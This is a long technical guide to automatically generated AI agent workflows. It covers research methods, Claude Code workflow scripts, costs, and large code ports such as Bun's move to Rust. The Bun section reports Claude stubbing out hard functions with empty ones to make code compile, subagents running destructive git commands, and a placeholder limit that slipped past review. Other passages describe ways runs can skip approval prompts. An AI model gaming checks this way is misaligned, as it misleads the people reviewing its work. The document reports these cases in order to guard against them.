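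The strongest support comes from *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, by Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues at Salesforce and three universities (2026). They compared six automatic workflow designers with asking one model five times and taking the majority answer. The designed workflows mostly did worse, at up to ten times the cost, although they helped the strongest models on very hard mathematics. The researchers then built a financial puzzle with parts that separate agents could solve in parallel. On this puzzle, GPT-5 with majority voting scored 57.0 per cent, and the best automatic designer scored 6 points higher at nearly twice the cost. Human experts designed a pipeline that used ordinary code to send each investor's figures to separate agents and compare the results. It scored 96.5 per cent at about the same cost as voting.

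The experts had an advantage because they knew exactly what the puzzle required, and models that write workflows have improved since GPT-5. Still, *BABA-Bench* supports the same conclusion. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that succeeded without breaking a rule rose from 29.8 to 91.5 per cent for one and from 44.0 to 97.2 per cent for the other. For these models, finding the route was harder than following it. If a team already knows the route, having a model find it again adds cost and can introduce errors.

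Yue and colleagues advise using as little flexibility as the work requires. If tasks differ mainly in difficulty, selecting a workflow is enough, and it can save a lot of money. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, puts a quick answer at $0.0015 and a long deliberation at $0.19. At 100,000 requests a day, the difference comes to $18,850, though sending a hard request down the quick path produces errors. Generating a workflow makes sense when tasks need different steps, and editing one makes sense when the run reveals facts that nobody could have planned for. Both need firm cost limits and clear stopping rules.

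The payments team can combine designs. It knows the order of the main stages, so it can fix them in code. Within the conversion stage, a fixed loop can give each file to an agent that works out how to rewrite it, and the tests check the result. If 30 files use the old library in ways nobody expected, the team can have a model write a workflow for those files alone. The team can review the main plan before the job starts, but it can review the script for the 30 files only after the model has written it.

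| Design | Choose it when | Main weakness | What a person can inspect, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | The job is short or exploratory, and each result decides the next step | It may stop early or lose instructions after compaction | Instructions and permissions before deployment, but never a complete plan |
| Fixed workflow | The steps are known, a reliable check exists and the job repeats | It fails on cases that nobody foresaw | The whole workflow, before deployment |
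| Fixed workflow with selection | The steps are known but tasks vary in difficulty | It can't add a missing step and may misjudge difficulty | Every possible step before deployment, and the selected ones at run time |
| Workflow generated before the run | The job is large and unusual, and its parts are mostly independent | It costs more, and the plan itself may be poor | The complete script, but only at run time and again for each new task |
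| Workflow edited during the run | Early results change what the job requires | Costs can grow unchecked, and an approved plan goes out of date | The current plan at run time, and each change as it happens |

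## Methods that search for or generate workflows

For the 30 files that use the old library in unexpected ways, the payments team could have a model plan the work. Researchers have built many systems that do this. Some search for a workflow before deployment, some generate one for each task, and others change the workflow during the run. Nearly all of them learn from an automatic score, such as the share of tests that a program passes, so they suit work whose quality can be checked automatically.

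### AFlow: searching before deployment

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) treats workflow design as a search through possible programs. Each workflow is a Python function that calls a model one or more times, each time with its own prompt, and uses ordinary loops and conditions to decide what runs next. The search can change the prompts and the code, but not the model or its settings. It can also use ready-made building blocks called operators. One operator reviews and revises an answer, another has the model write and run a program, and another picks the best of several answers.

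AFlow starts with a nearly empty workflow that makes a single model call. It then repeats five steps:

1. It selects a parent at random from the best workflows so far and the original one, with better chances for higher scores.
2. A model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments, makes one change to the parent. It sees the parent's code, a list of earlier changes to it with their effects, and examples of wrong answers.
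3. A second, usually cheaper model runs the new workflow five times on a set of validation problems.
4. The average over the five runs becomes the workflow's score.
5. AFlow stores the change, the score and whether the score beat the parent's, so that the editing model can use this experience the next time the same parent comes up.

The search ends after 20 rounds, or sooner if the top three workflows stay the same for five rounds. The chance of selecting workflow $i$ is

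$$P(i) = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha (s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha (s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates, $s_i$ the score of workflow $i$ and $s_{\max}$ the best score. The first term gives every candidate the same chance and the second favours high scores. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and $\alpha$ sets how much a difference in score matters. The paper's main text gives $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, while its appendix swaps the two values.

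Zhang and colleagues published the log of a search on competition mathematics. The table below lists the workflows in the log after three rounds. Its last two columns give the formula's results for the values in the main text.

| Workflow | Score | Chance of selection, scores as percentages | Chance of selection, scores as fractions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: one model call | 48.7% | 14% | 33% |
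| 2: also writes and runs a program | 52.4% | 40% | 33% |
| 3: also picks from several solutions | 52.8% | 45% | 33% |

Anyone who reimplements AFlow should check the scale of the scores. With percentages, the search selects good workflows more often without abandoning the others, but with fractions, as in the log, the choice is almost uniformly random.

In round 5, the search selected workflow 3. The editing model added a step that writes a detailed solution and changed the final step to compare several approaches. The new workflow scored 55.1 per cent, so AFlow stored the change as a success. In round 17, AFlow tested another change to this workflow, and the result scored zero.

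The scores in the log are also noisy. In three rounds, the editing model changed workflow 2 and described the change in almost the same words each time, but the resulting workflows scored 52.8, 52.4 and 47.2 per cent. Workflow 3, the best of these, beat its parent by only 0.3 points, far less than the 5.6-point spread among the three, so the search selects workflows partly by luck and not only for good design.

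Zhang and colleagues tested AFlow on six benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini running every workflow:

| Benchmark | One call | Best of five answers | ADAS | AFlow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA (linked questions) | 68.1 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (reading) | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
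| MATH (competition mathematics) | 48.6 | 50.4 | 35.4 | 56.2 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 |

AFlow's headline gain of 5.7 per cent is a relative improvement over the best hand-designed method, which answers five times and keeps the most consistent answer. The absolute gain is 4.3 points, and more than a third of it comes from the coding benchmark MBPP, where AFlow's workflow ran each program on one of the problem's own test cases and repaired it if it failed. The hand-designed methods were general prompting techniques that ran no tests, so part of the gain comes from test results they did not have.

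The other well-known figure, 4.55 per cent of GPT-4o's cost, comes from HumanEval alone. DeepSeek-V2.5, running a workflow that AFlow had found, matched the score of a single call to GPT-4o and cost about $0.03 instead of $0.64 for the whole test set. Most of the saving comes from using a cheaper model. Direct calls to DeepSeek cost about $0.013 and scored 88.6 per cent, so the workflow added 5.3 points for a little more than twice the cost. All these models are long out of date.

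Neither cost includes the search. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports spending about $44 on one AFlow search for a different task. At that price, a user who switched from GPT-4o would need to solve roughly 9,500 HumanEval problems before the savings covered the search. The payments team would do even worse. If it set aside 80 of its 400 files for validation, 20 rounds with five runs each could mean 8,000 file conversions to find a good way of converting the other 320.

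### ADAS: a model that programs new agents

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) came out a few months before AFlow and gave the designing model more freedom. In its method, usually called ADAS, a "meta agent" writes a whole new agent in each round, using a framework of fewer than 100 lines of code. The meta agent reviews its design twice for novelty and gets up to five attempts to repair code that fails. The new agent then goes into an archive with its score. In the next round, the meta agent receives the whole archive and instructions to produce a design that is interestingly new as well as good.

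When GPT-4 designed the agents and GPT-3.5 did the tasks, the best generated agent scored 53.4 per cent on multilingual mathematics, compared with 39.0 for the best hand-designed agent. On reading comprehension it scored 79.4, compared with 65.8. The gains in science and general knowledge were only three to four points, and the margins of error overlapped.

Later tests were less favourable to ADAS. In the AFlow comparison above, it did worse than a single model call. Zhang and colleagues blame the archive, which fills the prompt with more and more irrelevant code. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this explanation by varying which earlier designs they gave the meta agent. On average over four benchmarks, the chosen agent scored 52.2 when the meta agent got every earlier design, 55.9 when it got only the seven agents it had started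 with, and 55.2 when it got the seven best designs so far. All three versions beat the best starting agent, which scored 49.0, but the full archive gave the smallest improvement.

El and colleagues also asked when the design work pays for itself. Suppose it costs $C_0$ to design an agent that then costs $c$ per question and answers a share $p$ correctly. An existing agent costs $c'$ and answers a share $p'$ correctly. The new agent has the lower cost per correct answer once the number of questions $n$ satisfies

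$$n > \frac{C_0}{p\,c'/p' - c}$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, the design cost is never recovered. On two of the four benchmarks, the break-even point was about 15,000 questions, and on the other two the design cost never paid off. This calculation leaves out any cost of a wrong answer beyond the price of producing it. A team whose errors are expensive could justify a search after fewer questions, but a search for a single migration would still be hard to justify.

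### Generating a workflow for each task

AFlow and ADAS each produce one design for a whole class of tasks, even when those tasks differ widely. A generator can instead be trained to read each task and produce a workflow for it. Training the generator takes a lot of compute, but generating a workflow afterwards takes much less than searching for one.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ScoreFlow*, trained a generator on preferences. It receives a problem with a description of the available operators and writes a Python workflow. During training, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote eight workflows for each problem, GPT-4o-mini ran them, and each received a score between 0 and 1. The training method pairs a better workflow with a worse one for the same problem, and makes the generator more likely to write the better one. With the default settings, its loss is

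$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_w r_w - (1 - s_l)\, r_l\big)\right]$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the better and the worse workflow. The terms $r_w$ and $r_l$ measure how much more likely each workflow has become since training began, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A losing workflow that scored 0 counts in full, while one that scored 0.8 counts only a fifth as much, because it was nearly as good as the winner.

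The method also samples each pair with a probability proportional to the cube of its difference in score. A pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 is therefore 64 times as likely to be sampled as a pair with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, whose difference may be due to chance. On competition mathematics, these two changes raised the result to 64.4 per cent, from 60.4 per cent with ordinary preference training.

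ScoreFlow averaged 85.3 per cent on the same six benchmarks, compared with 80.6 per cent for AFlow. But Wang and colleagues ran AFlow with GPT-4o-mini as the editing model, whereas its developers had used the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *SPOGW* (2025), which presents a competing method, criticises ScoreFlow for relying on pairs and AFlow for settling on one structure too early.

*FlowReasoner* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator that reads a programming task and writes a program to coordinate several agents. The generator first learned to imitate designs by DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined the share of tests passed with measures of the workflow's complexity and diversity. The larger version scored 81.9 per cent on three coding benchmarks, against 75.6 for AFlow and 71.4 for OpenAI's o1-mini alone.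 Reinforcement learning added only 0.4 points to the score reached after imitation.

The comparison also favoured FlowReasoner. Its agents ran on o1-mini, while the automatic baselines kept a configuration from an earlier paper, which may have used a different model. FlowReasoner could revise its design for ten rounds on each task, using feedback that compared its result with the known answer. The baselines would probably also have scored higher with ten attempts and the same feedback.

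MaAS, introduced in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (2025), samples workflows from a large, layered network of operators rather than writing new programs. Each operator has a probability in each layer. For a given question, a controller samples operators for the first layer, then samples each later layer based on the earlier choices. Sampling ends at the maximum depth or when the controller draws an exit operator, so a workflow may be short. In training, MaAS runs the sampled workflow on a question with a known answer, computes a loss and adjusts the probabilities. It also uses written feedback to improve the operators. After training, a person could inspect every operator that might run.

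A new workflow for every task may also be unnecessary. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026) found that a small pool of workflows, each designed for a whole class of tasks, achieved most of what a separate design for each task could. It also replaced most test runs during the search with a model's own prediction of how well a workflow would do. Performance fell by 0.61 per cent on average, while token use fell by up to 83 per cent.

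### Changing the workflow during the run

A generator that writes the whole workflow in advance can't respond to anything that happens later. DyFlow, covered in the survey by Yue and colleagues, revises its next steps as results come in. *Workflow-R1* (Kong, Qu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes no advance plan. Its model reads the question and chooses one operator. After each result, it either chooses another operator or gives the final answer.

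Workflow-R1 has no fixed rule for when to change direction. In the paper's examples, an uncertain search result led the model to call a review operator, and a failed step led it to rephrase the question and try another route. In effect, Workflow-R1 is an agent loop with workflow steps as its tools. *FlowSteer* (2026) instead keeps an explicit workflow, which a model edits each round after reading the execution state. A person could therefore inspect the workflow between edits.

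Kong and colleagues reward an exact match with the correct answer and subtract up to one point for formatting errors. Their training method treats each thought and the operator call that follows it as one unit, but every unit in a run still gets the same credit.

| Method | Takes in | Puts out | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | A set of tasks with a scoring function | One workflow for all of them | Average score on validation problems |
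| ADAS | The same, plus an archive of earlier designs | One agent for all of them | Validation score, with instructions to seek novelty |
| ScoreFlow | One problem and a description of the operators | A Python workflow for it | Which of two workflows scored higher, and by how much |
| FlowReasoner | One programming task, with test feedback | A program that coordinates several agents | Tests passed, complexity and diversity |
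| MaAS | One question | Operators sampled layer by layer | A loss on questions with known answers |
| Workflow-R1 | One question and the results so far | The next operator or the final answer | Exact match, less a penalty for format errors |

### Whether the gains come from extra compute

Workflows usually call a model many times, and extra calls alone can improve a model's answers. A fair test gives a workflow and the method it is compared with the same budget, which most of the original papers did not do. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and several American universities, reran AFlow on its six benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini and recorded the costs. It also had a single agent work through AFlow's steps in one conversation, playing each role in turn. The paper's own method, OneFlow, searches much as AFlow does but has a second model review each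 design for cost.

| Method | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best of five answers | 73.1 | $4.92 |
| AFlow, separate model calls | 78.9 | $6.28 |
| AFlow's steps in one conversation | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow's steps in one conversation | 79.4 | $1.71 |

AFlow cost more than the five-answer baseline on five of the six benchmarks, so its advantage came partly from spending more. But OneFlow scored higher than AFlow for about a quarter of the money, which suggests that a well-chosen sequence of steps also helps, while separate agents added little. The costs for single conversations are estimates that assume perfect reuse of earlier computation, so real bills would be higher. The five-answer baseline also looks unusually weak, because it scored 37.7 per cent on competition mathematics, while one answer with step-by-step reasoning scored 50.9. Averaged over all six benchmarks,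 one such answer scored 75.3, so AFlow's real advantage was probably closer to four points than six.

This finding is more favourable than that of Jwalapuram and colleagues, who found that automatic designs mostly did worse than majority voting. The strongest evidence for changing a workflow during the run comes from *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (October 2026), which gave the single agent the same number of turns as the workflow on every task, not just on average. Its method, InFlowOP, beat the single agent by 7 to 12 per cent on five models. Building and running the whole workflow four times and keeping the best result cost about four times as much and brought little improvement. The workflow and the single agent may still have used different numbers of tokens, and the result comes from the method's developers.

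### Stronger models and new tasks

The evidence is mixed on whether workflows help less as models improve, as they would if they only made up for weak models. On HumanEval, AFlow's workflow scored 7.7 points higher than a direct call with GPT-4o-mini but only 2.3 points higher with GPT-4o, which had less room for improvement. Kong and colleagues found that the benefit grew on seven sets of factual questions when they replaced an older model with a newer one. The table gives the percentage of exact answers.

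| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 29.8 | 42.8 |
| MaAS | 27.3 | 37.2 |
| AFlow | 32.1 | 45.4 |
| Workflow-R1 | 33.1 | 50.0 |
| Workflow-R1 with a search tool | 50.7 | 51.1 |

Workflow-R1's lead over a single answer grew from 3.3 to 7.2 points. MaAS scored lower than a single answer with both models, although Gao and colleagues reported that it beat AFlow on code. A search tool raised the older model's score far more than any arrangement of steps did, but the tool added only about a point with the newer model. A team with a disappointing workflow should therefore check whether the model has the information the task requires before redesigning the steps.

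InFlowOP's gains show no steady trend either. They were about 7 per cent on the smallest model, 12 per cent on GPT-5.4-mini and 7 per cent on GPT-5.6-luna, the newest of the five. So workflows still helped some models released in 2026, but none of these experiments used the strongest models now available.

A workflow may not transfer well when the model changes. A workflow that AFlow found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8 per cent on HumanEval when run with GPT-4o-mini, while one found using GPT-4o-mini itself scored 94.7 per cent. The transferred workflow scored slightly lower than taking the best of five answers without any search. A team that switches models should therefore test its workflow again, and may need a new search.

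Hu and colleagues tested three agents designed for multilingual mathematics on other tasks. The best of them scored 69.5 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 43.6 for the best hand-designed agent. The three scored 70 to 72 on reading comprehension, which beat the hand-designed agents but fell short of the 79.4 scored by an agent designed for reading. They showed no clear gain on general knowledge. All of these tasks consist of questions with short answers, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to a migration or any other long job with lasting effects.

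### Generated workflows against a plain agent loop

Most of these papers compare workflows with a single answer or a fixed prompting technique, but someone choosing a design today would more likely start from an agent loop with tools. *FutureWeaver* (2025) compared workflows with such a loop, in the style of ReAct. Automatically optimised workflows beat the loop on a coding benchmark but did worse on two benchmarks of varied research questions. The research questions need very different steps, and the search had produced simple, generic pipelines that suited none of them particularly well. A larger budget hardly improved either these workflows or the plain loop.

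*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) compared the same kind of loop with fixed workflows that people had refined on development problems. The fixed workflows were usually more accurate and cost less than half as much on average. An evaluation of a generated workflow should therefore include a good hand-written workflow as well as the loop, because leaving out the hand-written one makes automatic design look better than it is.

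The 30 unusual files in the payments job resemble the varied research questions, but there are far too few of them to justify a search or training a generator. The team would instead ask a strong general model, without any of the training described here, to write a script for them. The team therefore can't judge how good that script would be from the results for ScoreFlow or FlowReasoner.

The scores used in these systems also leave out most of what could go wrong in the payments job. They measure correct answers or passed tests, and sometimes the complexity of the workflow. A workflow that converted every file correctly but dropped the database column too early could get a perfect score if the tests ran on a copy that didn't need the column. Hu and colleagues ran all generated code in isolated containers and inspected it by hand, and El and colleagues warn that such systems are hard to audit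 before deployment. The payments team would therefore have to block access to the production database during a search or test run.

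## Running a workflow script that the model has written

Claude Code, with its dynamic workflows, is the best documented product that could write a workflow script for the payments team. The script is a short JavaScript program that contains the loops and conditions and starts a subagent for any step that needs a model.

### From the request to the final report

Claude writes the script when a user asks for a workflow in ordinary words or types the keyword `ultracode`. According to Anthropic, the keyword now works only in a prompt a person typed. Earlier versions also accepted it from automatic messages, such as a comment on a proposed code change, so the commenter could start a run.

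The approval prompt at launch offers to show the script as well as the planned phases. The approver should open the script, which is usually short enough to read, because the phase names alone reveal little. A phase called "convert files" looks the same whether or not the script tells its subagents to leave the database alone.

In manual mode, the user can waive the launch prompt only for a workflow that they run by name, not for a script that Claude has just written. In auto mode, one approval also covers later launches of scripts that don't exist yet. If the user has also turned on the `ultracode` setting, which lets Claude decide when to use a workflow, auto mode skips even the first prompt. When another program starts Claude Code, there is no launch prompt, although permission rules still apply. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* recommends auto mode for these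 runs, so a team that follows the advice may approve one script and see no launch prompt for later ones.

The script runs in the background, so the user can keep working in the same session. A progress view shows each subagent's prompt, recent tool calls, result and token use. The script can't open files or run commands, so the subagents do that work. Their results go into the script's variables, and the main conversation receives only what the script returns at the end. This keeps 400 results out of Claude's context window, but Claude won't know about a failure that the script leaves out of its final result.

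### A script for the 400 files

Three functions do most of the work. `agent()` starts one subagent with a prompt and returns its result. `pipeline()` does the same work for every item in a list. `parallel()` starts a set of tasks together and waits for all of them. A script for the payments job might look like this, with the 400 file names supplied at launch through `args`:

```javascript
export const meta = {
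  name: 'replace-payments-library',
  description: 'Convert and review each file, then summarise open cases',
}

const editShape = {
  type: 'object',
  required: ['testsPassed'],
  properties: { testsPassed: { type: 'boolean' } },
}
const reviewShape = {
  type: 'object',
  required: ['approved', 'problem'],
  properties: { approved: { type: 'boolean' }, problem: { type: 'string' } },
}

const rows = await pipeline(args.files, async file => {
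  const edit = await agent(
    `Move ${file} to the new payments library and run its tests.
     If it already uses the new library, only run the tests.
     Change no other file. Do not run git or connect to a database.`,
    { label: `edit ${file}`, schema: editShape })
  const review = await agent(
    `Assume that ${file} contains a conversion mistake and look for it.
     Compare it with the last committed version. Do not edit anything.`,
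    { label: `review ${file}`, schema: reviewShape })
  return { file, edit, review }
})

const all = rows.map((row, i) => row ?? { file: args.files[i] })
const open = all.filter(r => !r.edit?.testsPassed || !r.review?.approved)
const summary = await agent(
  `Group these unresolved files by likely cause: ${JSON.stringify(open)}`)
return { total: all.length, open, summary }
```

Each file gets one subagent that edits it and another that reviews it. A file's review can start as soon as its edit is finished, without waiting for the other 399 files. The last subagent groups the unresolved files by cause. Ordinary code makes the list of those files, so no subagent can end the job early by declaring it complete.

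The two `schema` options ask the subagents to return data in a stated form. Otherwise they would return prose, and the script would have to work out from a sentence whether the reviewer approved. If the output still doesn't fit the schema after five attempts, the call fails with an error. A schema checks only the form of the answer, and the script can't run the tests to confirm a subagent's report of `testsPassed: true`, so the team should run the full set of tests itself before merging.

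The line that defines `all` handles missing results. When a subagent fails inside `pipeline()`, the run continues and leaves an empty value, `null`, in place of the result. The sample script in Anthropic's documentation ends by removing these values. In a migration, that could turn 400 results into 380 without any sign that 20 files were missing. The script above instead puts the file name back and counts the file as unresolved.

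### Patterns that scripts combine

Anthropic describes several arrangements that Claude often uses when it writes a workflow. Four of them would suit parts of the payments job.

| Pattern | What the script does | Possible use in the payments job |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | Starts one subagent per item and combines the results | Convert the 400 files |
| Adversarial checking | Starts a second subagent to look for faults in the first one's work | Review each conversion |
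| Tournament | Has several subagents attempt the same task, then compares their results in pairs until one remains | Choose a design for the error handling that many files share |
| Loop until done | Starts new rounds until a check passes or nothing new turns up | Find remaining uses of the old library |

The script above combines the first two. Its reviewer starts by assuming the code is wrong, which may lead it to report faults that don't exist. When subagents check work against a list of rules, Anthropic suggests adding a sceptical subagent that reviews the rules, to limit false alarms. In the payments job, a person or another subagent could check the rejected files before anyone rewrites them.

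A knockout tournament between $n$ attempts needs $n-1$ comparisons, so eight attempts take 15 subagents, eight to make the attempts and seven to compare them. Anthropic argues that comparing two results is more reliable than scoring each one, but gives no measurements to support this. A tournament makes most sense for a question that tests can't settle, such as which of several working designs will be easiest to maintain.

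Like an agent loop, a loop in a script needs a second way to stop. One of Anthropic's sample prompts asks Claude to keep fixing type errors until the check passes or two rounds in a row make no progress. Stopping when a search finds nothing new is riskier, since two subagents can overlook the same file. A plain text search for the old library's name is a better test of whether the code still uses it than a subagent's opinion.

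Anthropic's own engineers write that most ordinary coding tasks do not need a panel of five reviewers.

### What 801 subagents cost

The script starts 400 editors, 400 reviewers and one subagent for the summary. If each uses 30,000 tokens, which is only an assumption, the run needs

$$(2 \times 400 + 1) \times 30{,}000 \approx 24 \text{ million tokens.}$$

Claude Code shows a warning far below this level, but its hard caps would allow the run:

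| Limit | Value | The 400-file script |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warning, by number of subagents | more than 25 | 801 |
| Warning, by projected tokens | more than 1.5 million | 24 million |
| Cap on subagents at one time | 16 by default | 16 |
| Cap on items in one `pipeline()` or `parallel()` call | 4,096 | 400 |
| Cap on subagents in one run | 1,000 | 801 |

The projected total is 16 times the token threshold. The warning neither pauses nor limits the run, and it doesn't appear when the `ultracode` setting is on. If nobody is watching the progress view, the run continues.

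The cap of 1,000 would stop some reasonable designs. With a second reviewer for every file, the script would need 1,201 subagents. With two reviewers and another subagent to apply their corrections, it would need 1,601. The team could split this larger job into two runs of 200 files, each with its own summary and 801 subagents. Someone could then look at the first 200 files before the second run starts.

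Users can raise the number of subagents working at once from the default of 16 to 256. At the default, if each subagent takes five minutes on average, the run would take a little over four hours.

Claude may also write a much smaller workflow than the team wants. Claude Code's default guidance is to aim for fewer than ten subagents, or fewer than five on the cheapest paid plan. Nine subagents would have to convert about 44 files each, which brings back the problem of one long context. This guidance isn't binding, so the team should state in its request that every file needs its own editor and reviewer.

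Running the script on a small sample first would replace the assumed 30,000 tokens per subagent with a measured figure. Ten files need 21 subagents and, on the same assumption, 630,000 tokens, which is below both warning thresholds. Users can also set a token budget in the request.

### What runs again after a failure

Claude Code saves each subagent's result during a run. After a relaunch, it goes through the script again in the order the subagents started. A finished subagent normally returns its saved result without running again. A subagent that was still working when the user stopped the run starts over.

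Suppose a script starts subagents A, B, C and D in that order, and only B fails. On relaunch, Claude Code returns the saved result for A but reruns B, C and D, even though C and D had finished. It reruns every subagent that started after the failed one, without checking whether they used its result. If C and D did use B's result, rerunning them is correct, because B may now return something different. If each subagent was converting a separate file, rerunning C and D is wasted work.

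Editing the script has the same effect. The first subagent whose prompt has changed runs again, and so does every subagent after it. Rewording the prompt for the final summary reruns only one subagent, but the whole run repeats if the editors' prompts are reworded. Claude Code blocks the functions for random numbers and the current time inside scripts, because they could change the prompts from one launch to the next.

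If the 101st subagent in the payments script failed, a relaunch could run 701 subagents again, using about 21 million tokens. A new run with only the files in `open` would use far fewer. A single file takes three subagents and about 90,000 tokens. The team should also be careful with the key that stops an individual subagent, because Claude Code counts that as a failure. Stopping the whole run does not mark any subagent as failed.

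According to Anthropic, Claude Code versions before 2.1.305 could rerun finished subagents even when a script was relaunched unedited, if each item in a `pipeline()` used more than one subagent. The payments script has this structure, so the team should update Claude Code before a large run.

Saved results are available only if the user resumes the old session. In a new session, the workflow starts from the beginning.

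Resuming a run doesn't restore the files to their earlier state. An editor that runs again may find that its file already uses the new library, so the prompt covers that case. Repeating an edit is usually harmless, but repeating a payment or database command may not be. The merge, the deployment and the removal of the column therefore shouldn't be steps in this script.

### How other tools hold the plan

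OpenAI describes a demonstration in which an engineer had Codex rewrite Bazel Diff in Rust. Bazel Diff is a tool that helps decide which parts of a program to rebuild. Codex started subagents, maintained a long-term plan and created a "watchdog" agent to keep the work in line with the requirements. This setup relies on an agent to detect departures from the plan, whereas a Claude Code script fixes the order of the steps in code.

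Google's Agent Development Kit and LangGraph, an open-source library, are mainly for developers who write the workflow themselves. Google's kit supplies components for running agents in sequence, in parallel or in a loop. LangGraph saves its state during a run and can pause until a person answers, so a team can put a human gate in the middle of a workflow. In Claude Code, the team would normally split the job into two workflows instead.

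### Two large ports

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the most detailed account of generated workflows in use. It describes how Sumner used about 50 dynamic workflows to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product.

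Bun had 1,448 Zig files with about 535,000 lines of code. At the busiest point, four workflows ran at once with 16 subagents each. One subagent wrote or repaired code, two reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning. The port took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year.

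The 11 days of work used about 79 billion tokens, most of them repeated text that Anthropic charges less for. At the same average price, the payments team's 24 million tokens would cost about $50. The real bill could be higher, because short runs by separate subagents reuse less text.

Sumner did much more than start the workflows. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and read through the resulting guide. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, subagents sharing a working copy began running git commands that interfered with each other's work, including one that discards uncommitted changes. He had Claude change the instructions, and later divided the work among four separate working copies.

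For most of the 11 days, he read the output and had Claude correct the workflows whenever he saw a recurring problem. When he asked for code that compiled, for example, Claude replaced some of the difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

The port also had an unusually good verifier. Bun's tests contain more than a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they worked on both versions of the program. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that all the tests passed on every platform and that none had been skipped. He also read much, but not all, of the code alongside the original.

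Some mistakes still got through. The post on Bun's website lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and then broke), all since fixed. One came from a check that also made a necessary update. Rust leaves this kind of check out of the released version of a program, so the code worked in the developers' version and failed for users. In another case, a subagent set a limit to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment calling the value a stand-in. Neither the reviewers nor the tests caught it, and large projects later reached the limit.

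Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside a copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun. The new version was therefore in use on many computers by July.

GitHub took a more gradual approach when it rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, Stephen Toub, drove most of the work with support from a team. It describes using agents but not generated workflows, so the case is evidence about agent-written migrations more generally.

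| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Change of language | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size | 535,000 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| How the code was merged | All at once, after the tests passed | One component at a time |

GitHub published 135 releases during the port. Toub said he spent roughly three weeks on it, and estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. His estimate, like Sumner's, comes from someone whose employer sells coding agents, and nobody has tested either one by doing the same job without agents.

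According to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), it is true only in a narrow sense that a single engineer did the work with a team of agents. Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the new program to other software. No person read all 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review), so the average one contained more than 6,000 lines of Rust.

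In both ports, the old program showed what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex warns that agents are most likely to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down, and some of Bun's regressions happened this way. The payments team would face the same risk with any refund rule that exists only in the old library's code. If the two libraries can run side by side, the team could follow GitHub's approach and release a few converted files at a time. A missed rule would then affect fewer payments before someone noticed, as long as the team could still go back to the old database column.

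## Estimating and extending how many steps a run survives

Suppose each of the 400 editors in the payments script makes ten tool calls. The editing alone then takes 4,000 steps, and the team needs some idea beforehand of how much of the work will come out right. The simplest estimate gives every step the same chance of success $p$, whatever happened before, and treats any error as fatal. A run of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

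$$P = p^n$$

If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time. If a verifier catches nine errors in ten and the agent fixes them, the success rate per step rises to 99.9 per cent, and the same run succeeds about 90 per cent of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved the formula for the longest run that still succeeds with probability $s$:

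$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a run last ten times as many steps. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the first row from the second.

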